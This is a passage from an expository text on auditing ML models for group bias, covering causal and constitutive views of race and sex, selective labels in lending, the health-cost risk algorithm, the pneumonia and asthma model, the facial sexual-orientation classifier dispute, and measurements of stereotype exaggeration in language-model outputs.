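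Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument rests on the difference between causing something and constituting it. A thrown rock causes a window to break a moment later. A water molecule consists of hydrogen and oxygen atoms, so they don't cause it in this sense. Similarly, if attending Sunday Mass and accepting the Pope's authority are part of what Catholicism is, causal arrows between them and being Catholic would be mistaken in either direction. Modularity would imply that every Catholic could start attending a synagogue on Saturdays instead of Mass on Sundays without changing what "Catholic" means or any of its other effects.

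Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that individual Catholics can skip Mass, but causal graphs are meant to describe general relations between categories, and one person's absence from church doesn't change what Catholicism is. They also consider Pearl's defence that an analyst can define an intervention without being able to carry it out. They reply that intervening on a constituent part changes the thing itself. For example, removing a hydrogen atom from a water molecule leaves a hydroxide ion, which has different properties.

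Causal graphs of the Berkeley case treat sex as a trait with separate effects on career aims, choice of department and admission. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means in our society. If men and women had the same career aims and applied to the same departments, being a woman would mean something different, and the old effect of sex on admission might no longer exist. An analyst therefore can't assume that holding department choice fixed leaves the effect of sex unchanged.

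They also argue that sex discrimination is a distinctive wrong because of this social meaning. An admissions officer who rejects people for having attached earlobes is being irrational and perhaps unkind. If society treated people with attached earlobes as unsuited to mathematics and steered them elsewhere, rejecting them would be much more like sex discrimination. But a causal graph would set aside that social pattern as an indirect effect of earlobes.

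The objection does not apply to some causal questions, because a developer can edit the marker of sex or race in a model's input whatever sex and race turn out to be. The objection is also hard to apply without a way to distinguish what makes up a group from what results from it, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not provide one. A higher rate of asthma, for instance, seems more like a result of a group's position in society than part of what the group is.

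To address the related worry that race covers too many things to be a cause, Kusner and colleagues treat a change of race as shorthand for a set of more specific changes, each of which may be possible on its own. The analyst still has to decide which changes to include. In the employer's case, that means deciding whether poorer access to training is part of being in B or an effect of it.

### What people perceive when they perceive race

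Many researchers study how a decision-maker would respond to perceiving the same person as a member of another group, instead of asking what would happen if the person's race were different. They can approximate this change in perception by changing the name on an application. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) examines what such a perception contains.

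Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that when a prosecutor perceives an arrestee as Black, the perception brings beliefs and associations that affect how the prosecutor understands the rest of the file. This is a thick view of perceiving race. On a thin view, the prosecutor perceives only something like skin colour or ancestry. They cite psychological research in which people were more likely to interpret a push as violent when the person pushing was Black, and studies in which names associated with Black people led to beliefs about income and criminal records.

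Researchers often write the effect of perceived race as the average of Y(b, x) − Y(w, x), where Y is the decision, b and w stand for perceiving someone as Black or white, and x is the rest of the file. The same x can mean different things depending on perceived race, though the notation suggests otherwise. Suppose x is "no prior arrests" and the prosecutor believes that Black people face a higher risk of arrest. The prosecutor would then expect a clean record from the white arrestee but be surprised by one from the Black arrestee. Matching their records therefore creates a difference in how each arrestee compares with the prosecutor's expectations. Similarly, in the employer's case, a supervisor who knows that certificates are rarer in B might take a B worker's certificate as a sign of unusual determination.

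In a 2022 study, Gaebler and colleagues found that prosecutors charged Black and white arrestees with similar records at similar rates, and took this as evidence that perceived race had limited effects on charging. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann respond that any conclusion about discrimination depends on how prosecutors ought to treat matching records. If prosecutors may fairly take into account that Black people are policed more heavily, they would charge white arrestees more often than Black arrestees with matching records, without discriminating against white people.

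Hu and Kohler-Hausmann ask researchers to defend two assumptions behind such studies, rather than concluding that the studies are useless. The first is an account of what the perception contains, which further studies can check. The second is a moral standard for when two people deserve the same treatment.

### Treating race as a higher-level variable

In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) think that replacing race with perceived race raises the same problem, because perceptions of race are closely connected to perceptions of names and schools. They allow that social features may partly constitute race but argue that race can still be a cause. They attribute the difficulty to putting race and its constituents in the same graph, so they use two graphs, one more detailed than the other.

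They illustrate this with a bird trained to peck at anything red. An object's exact shade causes pecking in the detailed graph, while its general colour does in the simpler one. A mapping called an alignment connects the two graphs by assigning crimson and scarlet to red, and cyan and turquoise to blue. Nobody can change an object from red to blue without changing its shade, so a single graph containing both variables would violate modularity. With separate graphs, modularity has to hold only within each one.

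The alignment must also be causally consistent, which means that changing the shade and then translating the result into the simpler graph gives the same answer as translating first and then changing the colour. The alignment passes this test because the bird pecks at every shade of red and no shade of blue.

The same construction works for applicants. Suppose ancestry, home language and schooling together determine whether someone belongs to A or B, and employers invite applicants to interview at one of these two sets of rates:

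| Applicant | Group | Uniform rates | Uneven rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, mixed school | A | 30% | 30% |
| A, separate school | A | 30% | 30% |
| B, mixed school | B | 20% | 20% |
| B, separate school | B | 20% | 10% |

With the uniform rates, any change from A to B lowers the chance of an interview by 10 points. Group membership then has a well-defined effect, even though changing it requires changing something that constitutes it. With the uneven rates, the effect is 10 or 20 points, depending on which kind of B applicant the comparison uses. If nine in ten members of B attended mixed schools, the average effect would be 11 points. Giving the two kinds of applicant equal weight would make it 15.

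This answers the claim that causal models can't represent a category together with its constituents, but it doesn't establish that real groups resemble the uniform column. Mossé and colleagues note that changing "Greg" to "Jamal" on a résumé may have a different effect from changing Harvard to Howard, a historically Black university. They leave open whether any plausible alignment for race is even approximately consistent across contexts. The thick view of perception raises another difficulty, because the detailed graph must be modular too. If what a school means to an employer depends on the applicant's name, the analyst can't simply treat the two as separate causes.

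The choice of comparison also remains a moral question. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court heard the case of a man fired for being gay. The majority found sex discrimination because they compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. An analyst can represent either comparison with a suitable alignment, but choosing between them requires a view of what sex discrimination is.

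Hu and Kohler-Hausmann care about how a category's social meaning could change, and Mossé and colleagues also put this question in causal form. An analyst can ask whether a worker would have been treated better as a member of A, and also whether she would have been treated better if being in B no longer involved poorer access to training. The analyst answers the second question by changing the alignment itself, which changes what it is to be a member of B.

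### What an evaluator can do under each view

Under any of these views, an evaluator can change the group marker and measure the model's response. The result supports a claim such as "changing the marker from B to A raises this model's estimate by 16 points". Treating it as a measurement of the effect of race or sex on a person's life requires further argument.

An evaluator who accepts standard causal models can draw a graph, say which routes are unfair and why, and calculate the effects along them. Experiments can test some of those routes. For example, if the employer used a lottery to choose whose course to pay for, the results could show how much of the gap in performance comes from unequal access to training. When several graphs fit the data, *Implementing Causal Perception* (2026) recommends keeping them separate instead of merging them into a consensus model. The evaluator would report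 that the certificate model is counterfactually unfair if group membership affects access to the course, and fair if place of birth explains both group membership and access.

An evaluator persuaded by Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would start by describing what membership of the group involves in this setting and which similarities entitle people to equal treatment. The certificate model passes if workers with the same certificate status deserve the same estimate, but fails if poorer access to training shouldn't count against anyone. In the second case, the 16-point gap in its average estimates is evidence of a problem. The evaluator could also ask supervisors what they infer from a name or a certificate, instead of assuming that these have the same meaning for everyone.

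Under the causal-abstraction view, the evaluator would list the features that constitute the group and vary several of them, separately and together. If the effects were similar, the evaluator could reasonably report a single figure for the group. But if changing the name moved the estimate by 2 points and changing the school moved it by 12, an average of 7 would describe neither change, so the evaluator should report both figures and say which applicants each comparison represents.

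## Checking how the data were recorded

An evaluator who has settled on a causal question can often learn a good deal before testing the model, by finding out how the training data came about. There are three questions to ask, in this order:

1. Is the recorded outcome the one people care about?
2. Whose outcomes are missing, and what had already happened to the people whose outcomes are on record?
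3. What do the inputs really record?

Answering these questions requires someone who knows how the hospital, bank or website kept its records, but not access to the model's internals.

### Health costs as a measure of health

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so they use commercial software to predict which patients will need the most care. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, examined one of the most widely used.

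They obtained the tool's inputs and scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital, and linked them to the patients' later medical records and costs. Patients with scores in the top 3% automatically qualified for the programme. The tool did not use race as an input. Yet at the top-3% threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, while White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

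The explanation is that the developers had trained the tool to predict the next year's medical costs. This was a reasonable choice, since sicker patients tend to cost more and the programme aims partly to save money. But Black patients cost about $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so a tool that predicts costs accurately will rate Black patients as healthier than equally sick White patients. This tool did predict costs accurately. Among patients with the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. An auditor who compared the scores only with recorded costs would have found little wrong.

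To see how much the choice of outcome mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way, each to predict a different outcome. They then looked at the 3% of patients to whom each model gave the highest predictions:

| Outcome the model predicts | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
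| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group, but made the model somewhat less accurate at predicting costs. In a separate simulation, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier White patients above the original tool's threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses during the year, which no model can know in advance, so a retrained model probably wouldn't raise the share that much.

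The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own records of 3.7 million patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Predicting a mixture of health and cost, with the same inputs and training process, reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

This check is possible only if someone has a better measure of the outcome, at least for some people. The hospital could compare costs with diagnoses and blood tests, but the employer in the certificate example has only supervisors' ratings. Even a better measure may have faults. A count of chronic illnesses includes only diagnosed ones, and Black patients in this sample made fewer outpatient visits. If more of their illnesses went undiagnosed, the real gap in health was larger than the measured one.

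The comparison also doesn't explain why Black patients cost less. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including barriers that come with poverty, such as transport and childcare, and differences in how doctors treat Black patients. Health systems also assume that the sickest patients will benefit most from the programme, a causal claim that none of these models tests. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that institutions often use predictions to target help when rules based on each person's expected benefit may serve them better.

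### Loans that nobody made

A lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them, and a court finds out whether a defendant will return for trial only if a judge releases them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from medical testing, child welfare, hiring, policing, financial auditing and wildlife conservation.

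Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for loans. In each group, half have a steady income and would repay 90% of the time, and half have an irregular income and would repay 50% of the time. Loan officers approve everyone from A, but only people with a steady income from B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Approved | 1,000 | 500 |
| Approved applicants who repay | 700 (70%) | 450 (90%) |
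| Applicants who would repay if everyone got a loan | 700 (70%) | 700 (70%) |

The officers' prejudice against B has made B look better in the records, because only its safest applicants got loans. If the records don't include income, a model trained on them will predict a repayment rate of 70% for A and 90% for B. It will also do well in a test on held-out loans, because these went through the same officers. But if the lender relied on the model and approved everyone from B, only 70% would repay.

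What the lender can conclude about B depends on what it assumes about the 500 people it turned away:

| Assumption about the refused applicants from B | Estimated repayment rate for all of B |
|---|---|
| They would repay as often as the approved applicants from B | 90% |
| They would repay as often as applicants from A with an irregular income | 70% |
| None of them would repay, because the officers were right to refuse them | 45% |
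| No assumption | Between 45% and 95% |

The range in the last row is an example of partial identification, where the data narrow down the answer but don't settle on a single value. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses partial identification to study how well algorithms could trade off fairness and accuracy when the person who made the past decisions had information that isn't in the records. For some measures of error, it derives a range of possible answers. Getting a single answer requires assuming that outcomes are missing at random, meaning that approved and refused applicants with the same recorded details would repay equally often. It also requires overlap, meaning that every kind of applicant had some chance of approval.

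Both assumptions can fail in the loan example. If the records leave out income, outcomes aren't missing at random, because the officers used income to decide who got a loan. Assuming they are missing at random gives the wrong figure of 90%. If the records include income, overlap fails, because nobody from B with an irregular income got a loan.

The lender then has to rely on information from elsewhere. Credit companies have long used methods called reject inference, which *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes as filling in the missing outcomes of refused applicants, for example by extrapolating from approved ones. Extrapolating from A gives the correct 70% here, but only because people with the same kind of income repay equally often whichever group they belong to, and the lender can't confirm that from its records.

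Another option is to use the experts' judgement. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, propose adding to the training data where experts decide consistently. This may work well when doctors recognise the same emergency. But when loan officers share a prejudice, treating their refusals as defaults gives the figure of 45% and adds the prejudice to the data. De-Arteaga and colleagues also suggest using their approach to test whether a model trained on selective labels is likely to be unreliable or discriminatory. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* uses expectation-maximization, which alternates between estimating the missing outcomes and refitting the model to them. The estimates still depend on assumptions about how people made the original decisions.

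A lender willing to accept some losses could avoid most of these assumptions by approving a random sample of the people it would normally refuse. If it lent to 100 applicants from B with an irregular income, about 50 would repay, and it would learn that the groups are equally good risks. A court could not as easily release a random sample of defendants it considers dangerous. The problem continues after deployment, because repayment is recorded only for applicants the model approves, and the next model is trained on those records.

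### Asthma and intensive care

Even when everyone's outcome is recorded, the outcomes can mislead if people received different treatment beforehand. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known example, a mid-1990s project to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home.

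Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. But a simpler system that learned readable rules from the same kind of data produced the rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The project's doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) notes in *Transparent ML* that they may also have sought help sooner.

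Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care, 20% would die if treated at home, and the death rate among all pneumonia patients is 11%. A model trained on the hospital's records will predict 5% for asthma patients. This is a correct estimate of P(death | asthma), the risk under the hospital's usual care. Deciding who can safely go home requires P(death | asthma, do(treat at home)), which is 20%. The records contain few asthma patients treated at home, a gap much like the one left by the applicants whom the lender refused.

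Whether the model is wrong therefore depends on how it is used. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers such a model good for health insurers, who want to know what will happen under normal care, but thinks it needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments.

The project's researchers could have corrected the neural networks for asthma, but they decided against using the networks on patients because the networks might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody could see. For example, if doctors also treated pregnant women more aggressively, the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. They chose logistic regression instead, a less accurate method whose weights people can read and change.

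Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients and 46 features, with a type of model that is both accurate and readable. It adds up a separate contribution from each feature and from a few pairs of features:

log-odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + f(age, cancer) + …

Each f is a curve or chart that a doctor can inspect and redraw without changing the others. The new model was slightly more accurate than the alternatives Caruana and colleagues trained. It also predicted lower risk for patients with asthma, and for those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. They suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care.

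If the asthma term is removed, the model predicts the same risk for asthma patients as for others with the same remaining features, which would still understate their risk at home. An expert can instead redraw the term so that asthma raises the risk, but the data don't show by how much. Finding out would mean sending some asthma patients home, which would be unethical. If the developers delete asthma from the data and retrain the model, it may learn some of the same effect from features that correlate with asthma.

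Reading a model this way reveals a mistake only if the pattern surprises the reader. Doctors questioned the asthma rule because they knew that asthma is dangerous. A rule that members of group B perform worse at work might not surprise someone who already believed it, even if it arose in the same way. Some patterns are also hard to interpret. In the pneumonia model, risk jumps at about ages 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the first jump. They suggest that the second might occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, but they couldn't rule out chance.

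### Photographs and faces

The pneumonia records also contain inputs that don't mean what their names suggest. Heart rate is zero for 91% of the patients because the hospitals coded a normal or unmeasured rate as zero. A zero on one blood test usually means that nobody ordered the test. The model gives these patients a lower risk, probably because the zero often reflects a doctor's impression that the patient looked healthy enough to skip the test.

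*Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation* (Wang and Kosinski, 2018) started a well-known dispute over what inputs record. Wang and Kosinski took more than 35,000 photographs of White Americans from a dating website, converted each face into numbers using a neural network built for face recognition, and trained a classifier on those numbers. Given one photograph each of a gay and a straight person, the classifier correctly identified which was which 81% of the time for men and 71% for women. With five photographs per person, the figures rose to 91% and 83%.

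These percentages are for pairs of one gay and one straight person, so they overstate how well the classifier would pick out gay people in a crowd. *Author Note*, Kosinski and Wang's reply to critics, gives the example of 1,000 men, 70 of whom are gay. Of the 100 men whom a classifier with 91% accuracy ranks as most likely to be gay, 53 would be straight.

Wang and Kosinski reported that gay men's faces were on average slightly more feminine than straight men's, and lesbians' faces slightly more masculine than straight women's. They noted that this fits a theory linking sexual orientation to hormones before birth. If that theory explains the difference, the photographs would be recording something about biology.

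In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell proposed that the photographs mostly recorded how people chose to present themselves. They asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes/no questions. Straight women wore more makeup than lesbians, and gay men were more likely than straight men to wear glasses and to like how they looked in them. Guessing from eyeshadow alone identified the lesbian in a pair of women 63% of the time. Adding six questions about things like hair length, lipstick and working outdoors raised this to 70%, about the same as the classifier with one photograph. Guessing from height, which people can't choose, was right only 51% of the time.

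They also argued that camera angle could explain the apparent differences in face shape. A photograph taken from below makes the chin look larger and the forehead smaller, and they suggested that straight men tend to take selfies from that angle. The survey shows that presentation carries enough information to match the classifier's accuracy for women, but not that the classifier used that information. It also did not test the suggestion about selfies.

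In their reply, Kosinski and Wang accept that gay and straight people groom themselves differently, but note that the outline of the face alone gave an accuracy of over 70% for men and over 60% for women. They also tested the classifier on Facebook photographs, with similar results. They argue that the face-recognition network had learned to use fixed features because it was trained to recognise the same person in different pictures. These are reasonable points, but camera angle also changes the outline of a face, and people choose their Facebook photographs too.

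Leuner (2019), in *A Replication Study*, repeated the work with 20,910 dating photographs of people from many countries. The deep-learning classifier reached 68% for men and 77% for women. A model that used only the positions of facial features reached 62% and 72%. A third model used each photograph reduced to a grid of five by five coloured squares, too coarse to show the shape of a nose or jaw, and did about as well as the second, with 63% and 72%. The outline of the face was one of the best predictors in the original study but among the worst in the replication. The samples might explain this difference, because Leuner's was younger and more diverse.

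Leuner also tested some of the critics' suggestions. Balancing the photographs so that equal numbers of gay and straight men had facial hair hardly changed accuracy, and neither did balancing them for glasses. Neither cue alone explains the result, though balancing one leaves the others in place. Head angle was only weakly related to orientation, but Leuner had already excluded photographs with large angles. He also tested the models on photographs of three people, each shown with two styles of presentation, and each model gave both photographs of a person the same label. Six photographs are too few to support his conclusion that such changes don't affect the models.

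In *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation*, Dawei Wang (2022) covered more and more of each photograph until only a thin border of background remained, and a classifier could still predict orientation better than chance. A classifier that received only three numbers, for the brightness of red, green and blue in the image, also did better than chance. The border shows no part of the face, so photographs carry information about orientation that has nothing to do with face shape. How much face shape adds is still unknown. Kosinski and Wang argue that the answer may not matter for privacy, because a classifier that relies on grooming can still expose people.

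Evaluators can run a sharper test when they suspect a specific stand-in and have it on record. *Non-Causal Inference*, a post by a medical AI researcher, describes a model that detected cirrhosis, a liver disease, from electrical recordings of the heart. The researcher's group suspected that it was detecting ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen that often accompanies advanced cirrhosis and weakens the heart's electrical signal. The model did much worse on cirrhosis patients without ascites, and a model trained to detect ascites identified cirrhosis at least as well as the first model. The group suspects that models predicting race from chest X-rays similarly pick up differences in age and illness between Black patients and others in hospital databases. It found these models quite sensitive to such differences, but that doesn't establish how much of their accuracy depends on them.

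## Comparing a model's group differences with real rates

Once evaluators know what the records measure, they can compare the model's output with real rates. The model may match a real difference between groups, exaggerate it, shrink it, or show a difference where none exists. This comparison requires only a sample of outputs and a trustworthy set of real rates, so outsiders can do it without access to the model's internals.

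### Measuring exaggeration

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how a language model describes people in different jobs. She chooses a reference population, such as the American workforce in 2023, and looks up the share of women in each occupation. She then asks the model for 1,000 profiles of people in each occupation and counts the women.

Percentages are awkward for this comparison because they run out of room at the ends. A model can overstate a rate of 50% by 20 points, but not a rate of 95%. Log-odds avoid this problem. The log-odds of a share p are ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), which is zero at 50% and grows without limit as p approaches 0% or 100%. The evaluator fits a straight line through the occupations:

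log-odds in the model = a + b × log-odds in reality

The slope b measures how much the model exaggerates the differences between occupations. Suppose women are 12% of workers in one occupation and 88% in another, but 3% and 97% of the model's profiles for them. The real log-odds are −1.99 and 1.99, and the model's are −3.48 and 3.48, so the slope is 3.48 ÷ 1.99, or about 1.75. A slope above 1 means that the model exaggerates the differences, and a slope between 0 and 1 means that it shrinks them. The intercept a measures a general shift towards women or men.

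| | 12% women in reality | 50% women in reality | 88% women in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that matches (a = 0, b = 1) | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| Model that exaggerates (a = 0, b = 1.75) | 3% | 50% | 97% |
| Model that shrinks differences (a = 0, b = 0.5) | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| Model that adds women everywhere (a = 1, b = 1) | 27% | 73% | 95% |

In the first column, the last two models give the same figure for different reasons, so the evaluator can't tell from a single occupation which kind of distortion she has found.

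The line can also miss differences that the model adds. If two occupations are both half women, but the model makes one 20% women and the other 80%, no slope describes that difference because the real rates are equal. The evaluator has to look at the individual occupations. If all 1,000 profiles are men, the log-odds are infinite, and she needs a method that can handle extreme counts. The slope also depends on the scale. The earlier example has a slope of 1.75 in log-odds but 1.24 in percentages.

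Anyone making this comparison also has to decide what the model should match. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025) distinguish an empirical reference, such as census figures, from an ideal one, such as equal treatment of every group. A model can match one and be far from the other. When they asked GPT-4o mini to write profiles of people with typically male or female names, it made 99.8% of the men and all of the women politically liberal. The profiles were very unlike the actual American population, but the model treated men and women almost identically.

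People would not call every group difference in a model's output a stereotype. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, surveyed Americans on 80 everyday objects from a standard set of photographs. More than half of the respondents linked 13 of the objects with a gender, such as handbags with women and trucks with men. None of them linked keyboards with a gender, although earlier researchers had treated a model's link between men and keyboards as a stereotype.

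### Why people exaggerate real differences

Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, offer an account of how exaggeration arises in people. It builds on an idea from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, that people judge groups by their most representative traits. A trait t is representative of a group G if it is relatively more common there than in a comparison group, which they write as −G. They measure this with a likelihood ratio:

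representativeness of t = Pr(t | G) ÷ Pr(t | −G)

Traits with a high ratio come to mind first, so people give them too much weight. In one version of the model, the believed share of the group with trait t is proportional to the true share multiplied by a power of the ratio:

believed share of t ∝ Pr(t | G) × [Pr(t | G) ÷ Pr(t | −G)]^θ

The believed shares of all traits must add up to 100%. The number θ sets the strength of the distortion, and at θ = 0 beliefs are accurate.

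About 10% of Irish people have red hair. If the figure elsewhere is 2%, the likelihood ratio is 5. With θ = 1, the weight on red hair is 0.10 × 5 = 0.50, and the weight on other colours is 0.90 × (0.90 ÷ 0.98) = 0.83. Someone with these beliefs would guess that 0.50 ÷ 1.33, or 38%, of Irish people have red hair. They would be right that red hair is more common among Irish people, but their guess would be almost four times the real rate.

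If women make up half the workforce and people compare each occupation with the whole workforce, the formula gives believed log-odds that are 1 + θ times the real log-odds for every occupation. The slope is then 1 + θ, so a slope of 1.75 corresponds to θ = 0.75.

In this account, beliefs about a group depend on what people compare it with. Bordalo and colleagues tested this by showing participants a group of ordinary objects beside a second group. When they changed only the second group, participants' estimates for the first shifted towards the traits that now distinguished it. The account also implies that stereotypes require a real difference between groups, because if two groups have the same mix of traits, every ratio is 1 and beliefs about both are correct.

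Bordalo and colleagues note that many studies have found people's beliefs about race and gender roughly accurate, while the evidence that people exaggerate group differences is stronger for age and politics. In American surveys about politics, they found that people overstated the differences between Democrats and Republicans.

Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, put similar questions to six language models. The real positions came from party supporters, who had placed themselves on numbered scales for ten issues, such as whether the government should provide health insurance. The models estimated where each party stood. Jeoung and colleagues summarised the exaggeration with a number γ:

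estimate for Republicans = Republican average + γ × (Republican average − Democratic average)

Human respondents had an average γ of 0.44, while the models' averages ranged from 0.59 to 1.66. If Republicans really averaged 4.5 and Democrats 3.5, a γ of 0.44 would mean an estimate of 4.94 for Republicans, and GPT-4's γ of 0.89 would mean an estimate of 5.39. The values varied widely by issue, and all six models are now old.

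### From word embeddings to generated people

The first large comparisons of this kind used distances between word embeddings. *Semantics Derived Automatically from Language Corpora Contain Human-Like Biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) measured whether occupation names lay closer to female or male words. The results correlated strongly with the share of women in each occupation. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2018) used separate embeddings built from the texts of each decade of the twentieth century. Changes in the embeddings followed changes in the workforce, and they also agreed with surveys of people's stereotypes from the time.

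These studies showed that text contains information about real group differences and about attitudes towards groups, but they could not easily distinguish accurate differences from exaggerated ones. Distances between words can't be compared directly with percentages, and a high correlation means only that the occupations are in roughly the right order. In the table above, the model with a slope of 1.75 exaggerates the differences even though its log-odds correlate perfectly with the real ones.

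Evaluators can more directly test a model that writes about people, because they can count the people it describes. *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 1.5 million profiles of American workers in 41 occupations from GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium, and compared them with official labour statistics for 2023.

All four models exaggerated the gender differences between occupations, though Gemini did so only slightly. (The study's slopes are calculated differently from the 1.75 above, so the two are not comparable.) In the typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral each generated people of only one gender, and almost all the people GPT-4 generated were of one gender.

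A model can produce this uniformity without overestimating the gender gap in an occupation. Most truck drivers are men, so someone asked to describe one might reasonably describe a man. A model that makes the same choice 10,000 times will produce a workforce with no women, even if it would give the right percentage when asked. But choosing the most common gender can't explain all of the results. In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, most of the generated people belonged to the gender that is in the minority in that occupation. For example, women make up 23% of chefs, yet every model generated mostly female chefs. Among the software developers Gemini generated, 85% were women, compared with 20% in the labour statistics. Van der Linden and colleagues suspect that the model developers' attempts to increase diversity went too far.

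The results for race differed from those for gender. Averaged over the models and occupations, Black workers were 9 percentage points below their real share and White workers were 31 points below, while Hispanic workers were 17 points above and Asian workers were 12 points above. Part of the White shortfall may come from labelling, because the official figures can count a worker as both White and Hispanic, but the models gave more than one label to fewer than 1% of people. This is also one reason the four differences don't add up to zero.

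For Black workers, the slope was far below 1, so the models shrank the differences between occupations. They did this by generating hardly any Black workers in most occupations, with a few exceptions such as security guard and bus driver for GPT-4. A low slope is therefore a sign of fair representation only if the group's overall share is also about right.

The models also removed some real differences. Across the occupations with enough data, men earn a median of $7,592 a year more than women in the same job, but in three of the four models the median gap was zero.

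### A difference that the workforce does not have

Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, compared the apparent ages of women and men online with US census data. According to the census, women and men in the workforce do not differ systematically in age, but women appeared younger than men across nearly 1.4 million images and videos from sites such as Google, Wikipedia and YouTube. In the sales industry, women were older than men in every census year examined, but men appeared older in Google's images.

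The same pattern appeared in nine language models. In GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, occupations and social roles more strongly associated with men were more strongly associated with old age (a correlation of 0.87). Guilbeault and colleagues then had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, write résumés for 54 occupations under names matched for popularity and ethnicity. Applicants with female names were on average 1.6 years younger than those with male names and had 0.9 years less experience. When ChatGPT scored the résumés, it rated older applicants higher, and the advantage of age was larger for men.

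The effects on the résumés are small, and GPT-4o mini is no longer a recent model. Still, the direction of the effects is hard to explain as an exaggeration of a real difference between workers, because the workforce showed none. One possible source is the media's choice of whom to show. Women on the film database IMDb were on average 6.5 years younger than the men, based on their true ages when photographed. A model that learned from such material could have learned an accurate fact about celebrities and applied it to people in other jobs, such as accountants. Guilbeault and colleagues doubt that the entertainment industry alone explains how strongly text from many other sources links women with youth.

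The pictures may also change what people believe. In an experiment with 459 Americans, participants searched Google Images for an occupation, picked an image, and then estimated the average age of people in that occupation. For the same occupation, those who had picked an image of a woman gave estimates 5.5 years lower than those who had picked an image of a man. If such beliefs influence whom employers hire, they could create an age difference that did not exist before.

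### Asking a model and watching what it writes

The result can also depend on how the evaluator obtains the model's rate. In *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 695 people in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States about who usually does 12 jobs and 10 household tasks. They put the same questions to eight language models, including GPT-5.1, and then asked the models, without mentioning gender, to write scripts and other media featuring a person in each role.

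When asked directly, the models followed local opinion well. The five general-purpose models had an average correlation of 0.81 with the survey. Averaged over the 22 roles, the share of men rose from about 44% in the direct answers to 66% in the media the models produced, and for cooks it rose from 16% to 79%. Studies of film and television have found about three male characters for every female one, so the models may have learned from stories that characters are usually men.

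The shift was large in Hindi and Yoruba, smaller in Swahili, and absent in Hausa. When Kazemi and colleagues asked in English for stories about Indians, Kenyans or Nigerians, the shift was too small to distinguish from chance, so an English-only audit would have missed most of it. Telling the models to balance the genders didn't solve the problem. GPT-5.1's correlation with the survey fell from 0.45 to −0.22 because the instruction pushed the model too far towards women.

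The cooks in these scripts were mostly men, while the persona audit found too many women among both cooks and chefs. The two studies used different models and requests, so neither result shows how language models in general stereotype people who cook. An evaluator should test a model on the task people will use it for and in the language they will use.

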